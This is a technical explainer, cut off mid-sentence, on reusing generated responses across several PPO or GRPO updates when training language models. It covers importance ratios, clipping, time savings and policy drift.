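# Reusing generated responses for several PPO updates in language model training

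## What does PPO do with a batch of generated responses?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. A model acts, something scores the result, and the algorithm makes the actions that scored well more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later used it to train language models, first in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. More recently, developers have used much the same procedure with *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

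The language model trains on text that it has just written. Each answer is a *response*, and the responses that the model writes in one go, often several hundred, make up a *batch*. Writing them is slow, so developers often use each batch for several updates to the model's weights before generating the next. From the second update onward, the model is learning from text that a slightly earlier version of it wrote, and this mismatch causes most of the problems with reuse.

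### One iteration in order

Suppose a batch consists of 512 prompts with one response each. The training program first saves a frozen copy of the current language model. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The frozen copy, called the *generating policy*, writes the 512 responses token by token, and the program stores the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each token it chose.

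*REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, lists six model calls in one iteration of RLHF. The policy generates responses. The reward model, a *reference model* and a *value model* then each process the finished responses once to score them, and finally the policy and the value model train. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. It is easy to confuse with the generating policy because both are old versions of the same network, but the generating policy changes with every batch, while the reference model normally stays fixed.

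The reward model gives one score to a whole response, whereas PPO works on tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn that score into token rewards. The last token gets the full score, and the program subtracts a penalty, β log(π_old / π_ref), from every token's reward. Here π_old and π_ref are the probabilities that the generating policy and the reference model gave to that token, and β is a small constant. The penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the text that the reference model would write.

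The value model supplies the remaining ingredient, the *advantage*: how much better a token turned out than expected. At each position the value model predicts the reward still to come, V(s_t), where s_t stands for the prompt and all tokens before token t. If R_t is the token's own reward, then

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

measures the surprise at token t, and the program adds up the surprises from there to the end of the response with shrinking weights:

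$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

For language models γ is normally 1, so a late reward counts in full. The constant λ, often 0.95, controls how far ahead the sum effectively extends. Shen and colleagues point out that the program computes the rewards and advantages once, right after generation, and keeps them fixed while it trains on the batch. Â_t therefore still measures how the token compared with the value model's original prediction, no matter how many weight updates follow.

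The policy changes only at this stage. The program shuffles the batch and cuts it into *minibatches*. In each *update*, it computes a gradient from one minibatch and takes one optimizer step. The language model with all updates so far is the *current policy*. The value model trains alongside it by reducing the squared error between its predictions and targets that also stay fixed. One run through all 512 responses is a *pass*. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the usual nested loops. The outer loop reshuffles the batch for each pass, and the inner loop takes one optimizer step per minibatch. After the last pass, the program discards the batch. The current policy then becomes the new generating policy and receives the next prompts.

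### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

A policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the policy under training. After the first update the batch no longer fits that description, because a different model wrote it. Importance sampling is the standard repair. To average some quantity f over actions from the current policy π_θ when the samples came from π_old, one weights each sample by how much more or less probable it has become:

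$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[f(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} f(a)\right]$$

The weight is the *importance ratio*. For token a_t in a response it is

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the generating policy gave a token probability 0.40 and the current policy gives it 0.50, the token's ratio is 1.25. The program computes this ratio by subtracting the log-probability saved during generation from the new one and exponentiating the difference. It saves one log-probability per token so that it doesn't have to run the old weights again.

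The ratio corrects for the choice of token a_t but not for the text before it, which still comes from the generating policy. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, restate the theorem that accounts for this. The improvement from the old policy to the new one is at least the average of ratio times advantage, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies. The reweighted average is therefore a good guide while the policies are close and becomes less reliable as they move apart.

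PPO's answer is to remove the incentive to separate. Its *clipped objective*, which each update tries to increase, is

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the current policy, Ê_t for the average over the tokens in the minibatch, r_t for the importance ratio and Â_t for the advantage. The function clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) returns r if it lies between the two bounds and the nearer bound otherwise. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives bounds of 0.8 and 1.2.

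Suppose the token with ratio 1.25 has an advantage of +2. The unclipped term is 2.5 and the clipped term is 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Making the token more probable would not change this value, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 instead, the terms are −2.5 and −2.4, and the minimum is the unclipped −2.5. The gradient remains and lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its ratio is above the upper bound and its advantage is positive, or when its ratio is below the lower bound and its advantage is negative. The formula does not keep the ratio itself within the bounds.

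The ratio and the clip have no effect at the first update on a fresh batch. The current and generating policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and no token is near a clipping bound. The gradient of r_t is r_t times the gradient of log π_θ, so at r_t = 1 PPO's objective has the same gradient as the plain policy-gradient method it was meant to improve on. The ratio and the clip start to affect training only at the second update, so a developer who makes one update per batch is effectively using the plain method.

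*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which much of the work on verifiable rewards uses. GRPO runs the same loop as PPO, with the same ratio and clip, but has no value model. The program generates several responses to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It uses this number as the advantage of every token in the response.

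### Why PPO makes several passes

Schulman and colleagues wanted to make policy-gradient training more data-efficient. Standard methods made one gradient update per data sample and then collected new data. They judged that taking several steps on the same samples with the ordinary loss was "not well-justified", and in their tests it often led to destructively large changes in the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits these changes by maximizing the ratio times the advantage under a hard limit on how far the new policy may diverge from the old one. However, its optimization procedure is relatively complicated and does not work with networks that use dropout or share parameters between policy and value function. PPO replaces the hard limit with the clip and was meant to get the same reliability from ordinary gradient steps, making "multiple epochs of minibatch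 updates" possible.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested the clip mainly on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds on each and a million time steps of training per run. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Ratio times advantage with no clip averaged −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of a very bad result on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. With the clip, the average was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. All of these runs made ten passes over each batch. The experiment is good evidence that the clip makes ten passes workable, but it doesn't show whether ten passes beat one, since the paper never varies the number of passes by itself.

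The settings differed a good deal between the three families of tasks:

| Tasks | Time steps per batch | Minibatch | Passes | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | 2,048 | 64 | 10 | 320 |
| Simulated humanoids (Roboschool) | 16,384 or 65,536 | 4,096 | 15 | 60 or 240 |
| Atari games | 1,024 | 256 | 3 | 12 |

(The last column is arithmetic from the published settings, taking one simulated robot per batch for MuJoCo, where the paper lists no number. The two Roboschool figures are for 32 and 128 simulations in parallel.)

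These numbers are part of PPO's history, but they aren't guidance for training language models. The policy in the MuJoCo comparison had two hidden layers of 64 units, and updating a network that small takes very little compute. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says the common practice for language models is one to four gradient steps per batch, far fewer than 320.

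### Three practices that share the name

People use "reuse" to mean three different things. In the mildest sense, the program splits a batch into minibatches and goes through them once. Each response contributes to exactly one gradient, so the program reuses the batch but no individual response. With eight minibatches, the first update uses responses from the current policy, while the eighth uses responses from a policy that is seven updates out of date. By the 2017 paper's count, this is still one update per sample, as in older methods.

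Schulman and colleagues added several passes over each batch. Each response contributes once per pass, with a new ratio each time but the same advantages. So in addition to the staleness, the same 512 answers repeatedly push the weights in much the same directions.

In replay, the program keeps old batches and mixes their responses into later iterations, which PPO as published does not do. Montenegro and colleagues, who study simulated control tasks rather than language models, explain the difference. PPO's built-in reuse covers only data from the most recent policy and ends when the program discards the batch. Their variants train on a window of the latest batches, so one minibatch can contain data from several policies. Each old sample then needs a ratio against the policy that produced it, and its advantage was also estimated at that time.

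The replay buffer in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores each response with its log-probabilities from generation, its reward and the training step at which it was collected. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the fresh responses in every batch, adds old ones that had large advantages, and evicts any past a certain age, because a language model changes so quickly per update that stored responses can destabilize training. It reports better results than plain GRPO on mathematics benchmarks with three sizes of one model family. Replay is still the exception, though. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, describes training as overwhelmingly a matter of generating responses, taking a few gradient steps on them and discarding them.

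*Prompt replay* (2026) reuses only prompts, so it is not one of these methods despite its name. Its buffer stores prompts selected for intermediate difficulty, and the current policy generates new responses to them each time.

Gradient accumulation also resembles a pass through minibatches. When a batch is too big for the hardware's memory, the program can process it in pieces, add up the gradients and take one optimizer step at the end. Mei and colleagues distinguish the two by when the weights change. With minibatches, the weights change before the next piece goes through the model, while accumulation changes them once, after all the pieces. Every ratio is therefore still 1 under accumulation, because the weights stay the same while the pieces are processed.

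### Counting updates

The number of updates PPO makes on a batch equals the number of passes times the number of minibatches per pass. With 512 responses in minibatches of 64, one pass makes 512 / 64 = 8 updates, and four passes make 32. Four passes with the whole batch as a single minibatch make 4 updates. One pass that accumulates gradients over eight pieces of 64 makes 1. All four arrangements use the same 512 responses, so a reader can't tell them apart if a paper gives only the batch size or only the number of passes.

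The word "epoch" adds to the confusion. In the PPO literature it usually means a pass over the current batch, while in the rest of machine learning it means a pass over the training dataset, which here is the set of prompts. Papers on language models use it in both senses. For example, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an early OpenAI experiment on summarization, has a table that lists a million training episodes "or ~8.56 epochs", meaning passes through 116,722 prompts. A few rows down, the same table lists a "Number of PPO Update Iteration Per Epoch" of 4, where "epoch" must mean one batch of 512. A reader who took "epoch" to mean a pass over the prompts in both rows would calculate about 34 updates for the whole run, when there were actually about 7,800.

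"Four epochs" could describe two different things in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023). Its training covers 80,000 episodes from 20,000 distinct prompts, so it goes through the prompts four times, and it also makes "four inner epochs" over each batch. The model writes new responses on each pass through the prompts, while the inner epochs reuse the same responses. Each batch of 512 responses is split into minibatches of 32, so the four inner epochs give 64 updates. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) distinguishes the two more clearly, with "2 epochs of gradient steps" for the batch and "10 full passes over the unlabeled set" for the prompts.

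## How much training time does reuse save?

Reuse saves time by allowing more PPO updates per generation phase. The amount saved depends on how long generation takes compared with the updates, and this ratio varies a lot between training runs.

### Why writing takes longer than reading

As Mei and colleagues describe, a model first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (one run through the network's layers), which produces the first token of the response. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using each token as input for the next. A 4,000-token response therefore takes about 4,000 forward passes, one after another. In an update, all 4,000 tokens already exist, so the graphics processors (GPUs) can process them in parallel in one forward pass, followed by one backward pass that computes the gradient.

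Generating a response takes roughly as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the finished text, because each step processes only one new token and reuses the stored intermediate results for the earlier ones. But a GPU works efficiently only when it has a lot to compute at once, and one token per response isn't much. Generating many responses at the same time on each GPU recovers part of the lost efficiency.

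In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) timed the steps of PPO training for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, using eight GPUs and 1,024 responses per batch. With responses capped at 5,120 tokens, generating a batch took 181 seconds, about four times as long as the 43 seconds needed to run the finished responses through the same model once and record their log-probabilities. The policy's update took 160 seconds, nearly as long as generation, because it includes the backward pass.

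### Measured shares

People who write about this kind of training often say that generation takes about 80% of the compute. In *When to Stop Reusing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that it often consumes over 80% of the GPU hours in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. They cite *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* by Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues (2026), who write only that generation "may consume more than 80%" of those hours and give no measurement or citation for it.

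Arnal and colleagues estimate that for Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, generating a batch takes 5.28 times as much compute as training on it, which makes generation 84% of the total. This estimate covers only one model on one mathematics dataset. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that puts generation at around 80% of training time.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, collected earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for tasks with long outputs, over 90% of the time per iteration. Their own measurements were lower. Over the first 60 iterations, generation took 49% of the time on prompts modelled on production use, and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. They attribute the gap to their shorter responses. They say the share also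 depends on the model's size, the number of responses per prompt, the time needed to compute rewards and how the software schedules the work, among other things.

Li and colleagues found the lowest shares of time spent on generation. With responses capped at 4,096 tokens, generation took 135 of the 490 seconds in a PPO step, or 28%. With a 5,120-token cap, it took 181 of 582 seconds, or 31%. Short responses can't explain these low shares, because the batch averaged nearly 3,800 tokens per response.

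The value model explains part of the gap. It is typically as large as the policy, and its update alone took 151 of the 582 seconds. When Li and colleagues froze it, the step fell to 421 seconds and generation's share rose to 42%. GRPO doesn't train a value model, and as Tian and colleagues point out, its several responses per prompt shift the time further towards generation. This still leaves a wide gap between 42% and 80%. Hardware, software and tasks all differ between these studies. I wouldn't expect any one figure to carry over to a new setup, so developers have to time their own.

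*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* presents the contrary view that generating responses takes relatively few resources, because a language model needs only forward passes, whereas classical reinforcement learning needs resource-intensive interaction with an environment. That comparison is reasonable for a robot, but whether to reuse a batch depends on how long generating text takes compared with updating on it, using the same hardware. The contrast also weakens when the model uses tools, since Tian and colleagues note that waiting for a tool can take up most of the time of a request.

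### The saving from several passes

Let G be the time to generate a batch and U the time for one pass of updates over it. An iteration with K passes takes G + KU. In an ordinary iteration, which has one pass, generation's share of the time is g = G/(G + U).

Now suppose that each extra pass improved the model as much as a pass over a fresh batch would. The K passes would then do the work of K ordinary iterations, which would take K(G+U). The speed-up would be

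$$\frac{K(G+U)}{G+KU} = \frac{K}{g + K(1-g)}$$

As K grows, the generation time per pass shrinks towards zero, but the updates still take as long as before, so the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1−g).

If generation takes 80 seconds and a pass takes 20, then g = 0.8. Four ordinary iterations take 400 seconds, while generating once and making four passes takes 160, which is 2.5 times faster. If generation takes 28 seconds and a pass takes 72, the same proportions as in the 490-second step, four ordinary iterations still take 400 seconds, but generating once and making four passes takes 316, which is only about 1.27 times faster.

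| Generation share g | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | Limit | Least useful worth of a second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.28 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.72 |

The last column drops the assumption that a repeated pass is as good as a fresh one. Say the second pass gives a fraction w of the improvement that a fresh batch would give. It takes time U, while a fresh batch with its own pass takes G+U. The second pass is therefore the better use of time only if w/U is larger than 1/(G+U), which means

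$$w > \frac{U}{G+U} = 1-g$$

Whether reuse saves time depends on g, the share of an ordinary iteration spent generating responses. If a second pass over the same responses gives 0.6 times the improvement of a pass over fresh ones, the two passes together give 1.6 times the improvement of an ordinary iteration. At g = 0.8, they take 1.2 times as long, so training is a third faster. At g = 0.28, they take 1.72 times as long, so training is about 7% slower than with no reuse.

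Each extra pass that saves time also raises the threshold for the next one, which has to beat the improved rate. In the g = 0.8 example, a second pass must be worth more than 0.2 of a fresh pass to save time, and a third must be worth more than about 0.27. Any further pass must therefore be worth at least 1−g of a fresh one, and later passes usually need to be worth more.

The formula leaves out other work that the program does only once per batch, however many passes it makes. In the 582-second step, recording the log-probabilities took 43 seconds, the value model's predictions took 38, and computing advantages and copying the new weights to the generating program together took 6. Including this work in G raises g from 0.31 to 0.46, so four passes could make training at most 1.53 times faster, compared with 1.30 when G covers generation alone. The 1.27 for the 490-second step is too low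 for the same reason. These speedups are only calculated, since Li and colleagues made one update per batch in their main runs.

In every other respect, these speed-ups are upper bounds, because they assume that a fourth pass over the same responses is as useful as a first pass over new ones. The fourth pass adds no new answers or rewards, and the policy has changed since it generated the responses. In a test by Tian and colleagues, reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses slowed learning and lowered final performance, so the repeated data was much less useful than new data in that test. An extra pass can also do harm, in which case w is negative and the pass isn't worthwhile for any value of g.

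The reduction in responses overstates how much training time reuse saves. Miao and colleagues, who stop reusing a batch when a warning signal appears, cut the number of responses by a factor of 2.64 on mathematics with a four-billion-parameter model, but cut training time by a factor of only 1.45. With the same model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where collecting a response takes many interactions, the factors were much closer, at 2.50 and 2.14. The formula predicts this when generation takes a larger share of the training time.

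Reuse also saves no time unless the developer then generates fewer batches. Tian and colleagues describe RePO, a replay method that outperformed GRPO in some cases but lengthened training by around 15% because it made extra updates on old responses.

### What splitting a batch saves

Splitting a batch into minibatches changes the length of an iteration little or not at all. Suppose a program generates 512 responses and makes one pass over them, with either a single update from all 512 or eight updates from 64 each. Either way, it generates 512 responses and runs forward and backward passes over all of them, so the iteration takes about G + U. If the eight updates make v times as much progress as the single large one, training is v times as fast, whatever g is.

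With the minibatch size fixed at 64, a program could alternate eight times between generating 64 responses and making an update, or it could generate all 512 responses and then make eight updates. Both methods generate 512 responses, make eight updates and use each response once. The larger batch saves only the time spent switching between generation and training.

In the runs by Li and colleagues, switching, which meant computing advantages and copying weights, took only 6 of the 582 seconds. If a program divided the same work into eight smaller cycles and spent the full 6 seconds in each, it would take 42 seconds longer, or about 7%.

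Frequent switching also slows training in ways this figure doesn't include. Response lengths vary, and when generation and training take turns, updates can't begin until the longest response is complete. Gholipour and colleagues describe GPUs that finish early and sit idle. Splitting one large generation phase into eight small ones means eight such waits instead of one. A small batch can also leave each GPU with too few responses to generate at once, so it runs below capacity. These effects favour larger batches, but the later updates then use responses from an older policy.

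### When generation and updates overlap

So far, generating responses and updating the policy have taken turns, but in *asynchronous* training they run at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. The generating group runs continuously and receives a copy of the new weights every few updates. An iteration then takes closer to the time of the longer step than to the combined time of both.

Reuse still saves compute when generation and training run at the same time, because generation occupies GPUs, and a developer who needs fewer responses can assign more of those GPUs to training. Arnal and colleagues calculate the total compute per update from C, the compute that one update takes excluding generation, W, the number of generating GPUs, and T, the number of training GPUs. Without reuse, the two groups keep pace only if W/T equals G/U (with G and U now measured in GPU time), and each update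 takes C(1 + G/U) in total. With a store of old responses, the training group never has to wait, and each update takes C(1 + W/T). Moving GPUs from generation to training therefore reduces the compute per update, and each response is used more often.

With an estimated G/U of 5.28 and eight GPUs, using six for generation and two for updates reduces the time per update to 0.65 of the time without reuse, and the program uses each response 1.78 times on average. With five for generation and three for updates, the time falls to 0.43 and the average rises to 3.42 uses. With four for each, the time falls to 0.32 and the average rises to seven uses.

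The saving over a whole run is smaller than the saving per update. Arnal and colleagues report saving up to 40% of the compute with no loss of accuracy in their main example, which has a five-to-three split and ten random seeds. If the run uses 0.6 of the original compute and each update uses 0.43 of the compute of an original update, the run contains about 1.4 times as many updates. An average update on partly reused data was therefore worth roughly 0.7 of an update on fresh data, which is far above the break-even value for a model whose generation takes 84% of the compute.

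If a developer can't move GPUs between generation and training, the value of an extra pass depends on which group is waiting. When the training GPUs are idle because responses arrive too slowly, another pass takes no additional time, so it is worthwhile if it improves the model at all. When the training GPUs are the slower group, there is already a backlog of finished responses, and a second pass over old ones only delays the use of newer ones. With Qwen3-4B on eight GPUs, Tian and colleagues found that idle time could reach 60% of an iteration, depending on how they divided the GPUs.

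Shifting GPUs to fix such an imbalance is slow if the program has to restart its generation and training software. Tian and colleagues timed a restart at 228 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and 369 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model on 128. Their system keeps both kinds of software ready on every GPU and changes a GPU's role within seconds. When new responses run short, it also reuses recent ones for up to a set fraction of each batch. They report up to 2.06 times the throughput of other systems, with comparable or better final performance. That figure also reflects the system's faster generation and movable GPUs, so it doesn't show how much reuse contributed.

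Asynchrony has its own drawback, because the generating GPUs work with old weights. Many systems keep them just one version behind. Tian and colleagues found that allowing a longer lag soon stops making training faster, because the lag only removes idle time and the model still has to generate every response. Reuse reduces the number of responses needed, so it can save compute even after asynchrony has removed the idle time.

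However, reuse and asynchronous training both add to the mismatch between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained. In asynchronous training, a response may already be several updates old when the program first uses it, so its importance ratios can differ from 1 even at the first update. Each further pass makes the response older.

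## Why does the model drift away from its own responses during reuse?

Each update changes the model's weights, but the responses in the batch stay the same. *Drift* is the difference that develops between the current policy and the policy that generated the responses while the batch is in use.

At the first update, the model is the same as the one that generated the responses, so every importance ratio is 1. The model uses the same weights for all tokens, so a step computed from one minibatch changes the probability of almost every token in the batch, including tokens in minibatches it hasn't trained on yet. At the second update, most ratios are therefore a little above or below 1.

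Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the difference in weights as the sum of the steps taken since the last refresh of the generating policy:

$$\theta - \theta_{\text{old}} = \sum_{j} \eta_j u_j$$

Here u_j is the step that the optimizer proposes at update j, and the learning rate η_j scales it. The drift therefore depends on the size and direction of the steps as well as their number. Steps in different directions partly cancel, but repeated passes over the same responses are likely to produce steps in similar directions, which add up.

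With one pass over eight minibatches, the policy being trained is on average 3.5 updates ahead of the policy that generated the responses. With four passes, the average is 15.5. Generating a new batch resets the gap to zero, but the weights keep every earlier change, including the harmful ones.

### The product that PPO leaves out

The importance ratio doesn't account for the text before the token. The probability of the whole text up to token t is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To estimate what the current policy would experience, the program would have to weight token t by the ratio of two such products. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, derive the exact gradient:

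$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\prod_{i \le t} r_i\right) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

J is the expected reward, r_i is the ratio of token i, and the last factor is the token's advantage under the current policy. PPO and GRPO replace the product with r_t alone.

The two weights can differ greatly. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more probable, so every ratio is 1.01. PPO gives the last token a weight of 1.01, but the exact weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the exact weight is about 1/23,000. Both ratios are well inside the usual clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2.

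In practice some ratios in a response are above 1 and some below, so the product is less extreme, but it still varies too much to use. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05, so that most ratios lie between 0.95 and 1.05, and that tokens vary independently. For responses of 4,000 tokens, the typical product is then about 1/150. Only about 6% of responses have a product above 1, and the largest in a batch of 512 is around 100. A handful of responses would supply most of the gradient, and most of the compute used to generate the hundreds of others would be wasted.

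Lei and colleagues also point out that the extreme values tend to occur near the ends of responses, so the exact weight treats early and late tokens very differently. They tested the exact weight on Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, with responses that were 64 to 79 updates old. The model averaged 52.7% across seven mathematics benchmarks with the full product, and 56.6% with CISPO, which differs only in weighting each token by its own ratio. Both methods capped the weight at 5. A compromise between the two, which a later section describes, did better than either.

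### What the shortcut gets wrong

The shortcut is a good approximation for small changes. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each ratio as 1 + δ_i, so that the product over a response becomes

$$\prod_i (1+\delta_i) \approx 1 + \sum_i \delta_i$$

if one ignores terms in which several δs are multiplied together. The gradient of the right-hand side is a sum over tokens in which each token has its own ratio as its weight, which is the shortcut. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. At a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Whether the shortcut holds therefore depends on how far the ratios have moved over the whole response, and a change that is harmless for a 100-token summary can be too large for a 10,000-token proof.

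Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the improvement bound behind PPO to language models. The penalty for the distance between the two policies becomes

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T is the maximum response length and D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any position. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Responses that are four times as long make this penalty about 16 times as large, so D would have to be a quarter of its size to compensate.

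The bound is far too pessimistic to use as a limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and D = 0.001, the penalty is about 2, which is more than any possible improvement. Training often still works at larger values of D.

Suppose a response solves a geometry problem with coordinates, and the first few updates make that opening 50 times less likely. The tokens after the opening may still have ratios near 1, because the model would continue in much the same way after that opening. With the shortcut, PPO trains on these tokens at full weight even though the policy now rarely writes them, while the exact formula would give them about a fiftieth of that weight.

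It is harder to tell how much of the damage in real training comes from this error. Lei and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, making 16 updates per batch and delaying the use of each batch by a set number of iterations. The average score was 57.8% with no delay, 46.4% with a delay of two iterations, and 47.0% with a delay of four. CISPO has the same error, but its score fell only from 58.7% with no delay to 56.8% and 56.6% with the same two delays. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat tokens with extreme ratios, so the missing product can't explain most of GRPO's drop. These scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later collapse.

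### Rare tokens

The ratio measures relative change, so a token with a tiny probability can have a very large ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10, although its probability has changed by only 0.0009. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, an example that Qi and colleagues use, its ratio is about 0.81, although its probability has changed by 0.19, more than 200 times as much.

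A batch can contain many rare tokens even though each one is unlikely. *BandPO* (2026) attributes their number to long reasoning and to sampling many responses per prompt. A batch of 512 responses with 4,000 tokens each contains about two million tokens. If the model picks a token this rare once in 10,000 positions, the batch contains about 200 of them.

These tokens can have a very large effect on the gradient. Before clipping, the gradient with respect to a chosen token's logit is its ratio times its advantage times one minus its current probability. For a token with probability 0.99 and ratio 1, that is 0.01 times the advantage. For the token that rose to 0.001, it is about 10 times the advantage, or about a thousand times as much.

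Miao and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can arise during reuse. An update shifts the shared weights slightly, which multiplies the probabilities of some rare tokens. The large ratios of these tokens increase their gradients at the next update, which shifts the weights more and inflates other ratios. Clipping stops this for tokens with a positive advantage, but not for those with a negative advantage. A token with a negative advantage can still become more probable if, for instance, updates on other responses raise the probability of the same word in similar contexts.

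Miao and colleagues found signs of this in six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and three kinds of tasks in which the model acts in several steps. With a fixed number of updates on each batch, the models first learned faster than with a single update and then got much worse. As performance fell, the weights of the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary its score, suddenly began changing much faster, while the middle layers stayed steady. Runs without reuse showed no such surge, even over the full length of training. The surge fits the account, since under their analysis gradients from rare tokens should concentrate in the output layer, but it doesn't prove that rare tokens started the collapse.

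Qi and colleagues found a different cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it was known to be able to solve, using importance ratios but no clipping, and training collapsed. They then blocked only the updates on tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This kept training stable, though it blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started above 0.5, so the collapse came from further lowering the probability of tokens that had been likely.

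The two findings are compatible. If a likely token has lost at least half its probability, its ratio is at most 0.5, and PPO's clip already removes its gradient when its advantage is negative. Miao and colleagues used clipping in their runs, so the harm probably came from tokens whose gradients the clip did not remove.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *BAPO* that most tokens in their GRPO runs had negative advantages, and that these tokens contributed most of the training objective. Models write longer answers to questions they find difficult, so wrong answers contain more tokens, and early in training most answers are wrong. Xi, Guo and colleagues also found that tokens with very high or very low ratios tended to have low probabilities.

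### Fitting the noise in one batch

Drift isn't the only cost of reuse. Rewards and advantages are noisy, and repeated updates on one batch fit the same noise repeatedly.

Suppose GRPO generates eight responses to a hard problem, and one reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Its reward is 1 and the others get 0, so every token in that response, including the faulty steps, gets an advantage of about +2.6. One update makes the faulty reasoning slightly more likely. If the program then generates eight new responses, the same reasoning will usually give a wrong answer and get a negative advantage, but if it makes three more passes over the old responses instead, it rewards the faulty reasoning three more times. Errors by a reward model or a value model cause the same problem.

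Importance weights can't remove this, because they correct for the difference between the policy that wrote the responses and the one being trained, and the noise would be there even if the two were identical. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general argument that importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's reward only if the policy doesn't depend on the data used for the estimate. Once the policy has been improved on a batch, the same batch overestimates its reward. The paper proves this for a single gradient step under mild assumptions and shows that in the worst case the estimate can be very high while the true reward is very low. It studies algorithms that store old experience rather than language models, but the argument doesn't depend on what the policy produces.

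Making each step smaller doesn't help much either, because four passes at a quarter of the learning rate move the weights about as far as one pass at the full rate, in a direction estimated from the same 512 responses. More responses would average out the noise in that estimate, but further passes don't add any new responses.

The program computes the advantages only once, so they also go out of date. Suppose two of eight responses to a prompt were right, so the average reward was 0.25 and a right answer was 0.75 better than average. If the policy has since learned to solve the problem half the time, a right answer is now only 0.5 better than average. The program still uses 0.75, so it keeps reinforcing right answers as strongly as it did at the start. Correcting the ratios doesn't fix this, because they change how much a token counts but not its advantage.

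### Mismatch before the first update

So far the ratio at the first update has been exactly 1, which assumes that the same software computes both probabilities. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Zheng and colleagues split the ratio accordingly:

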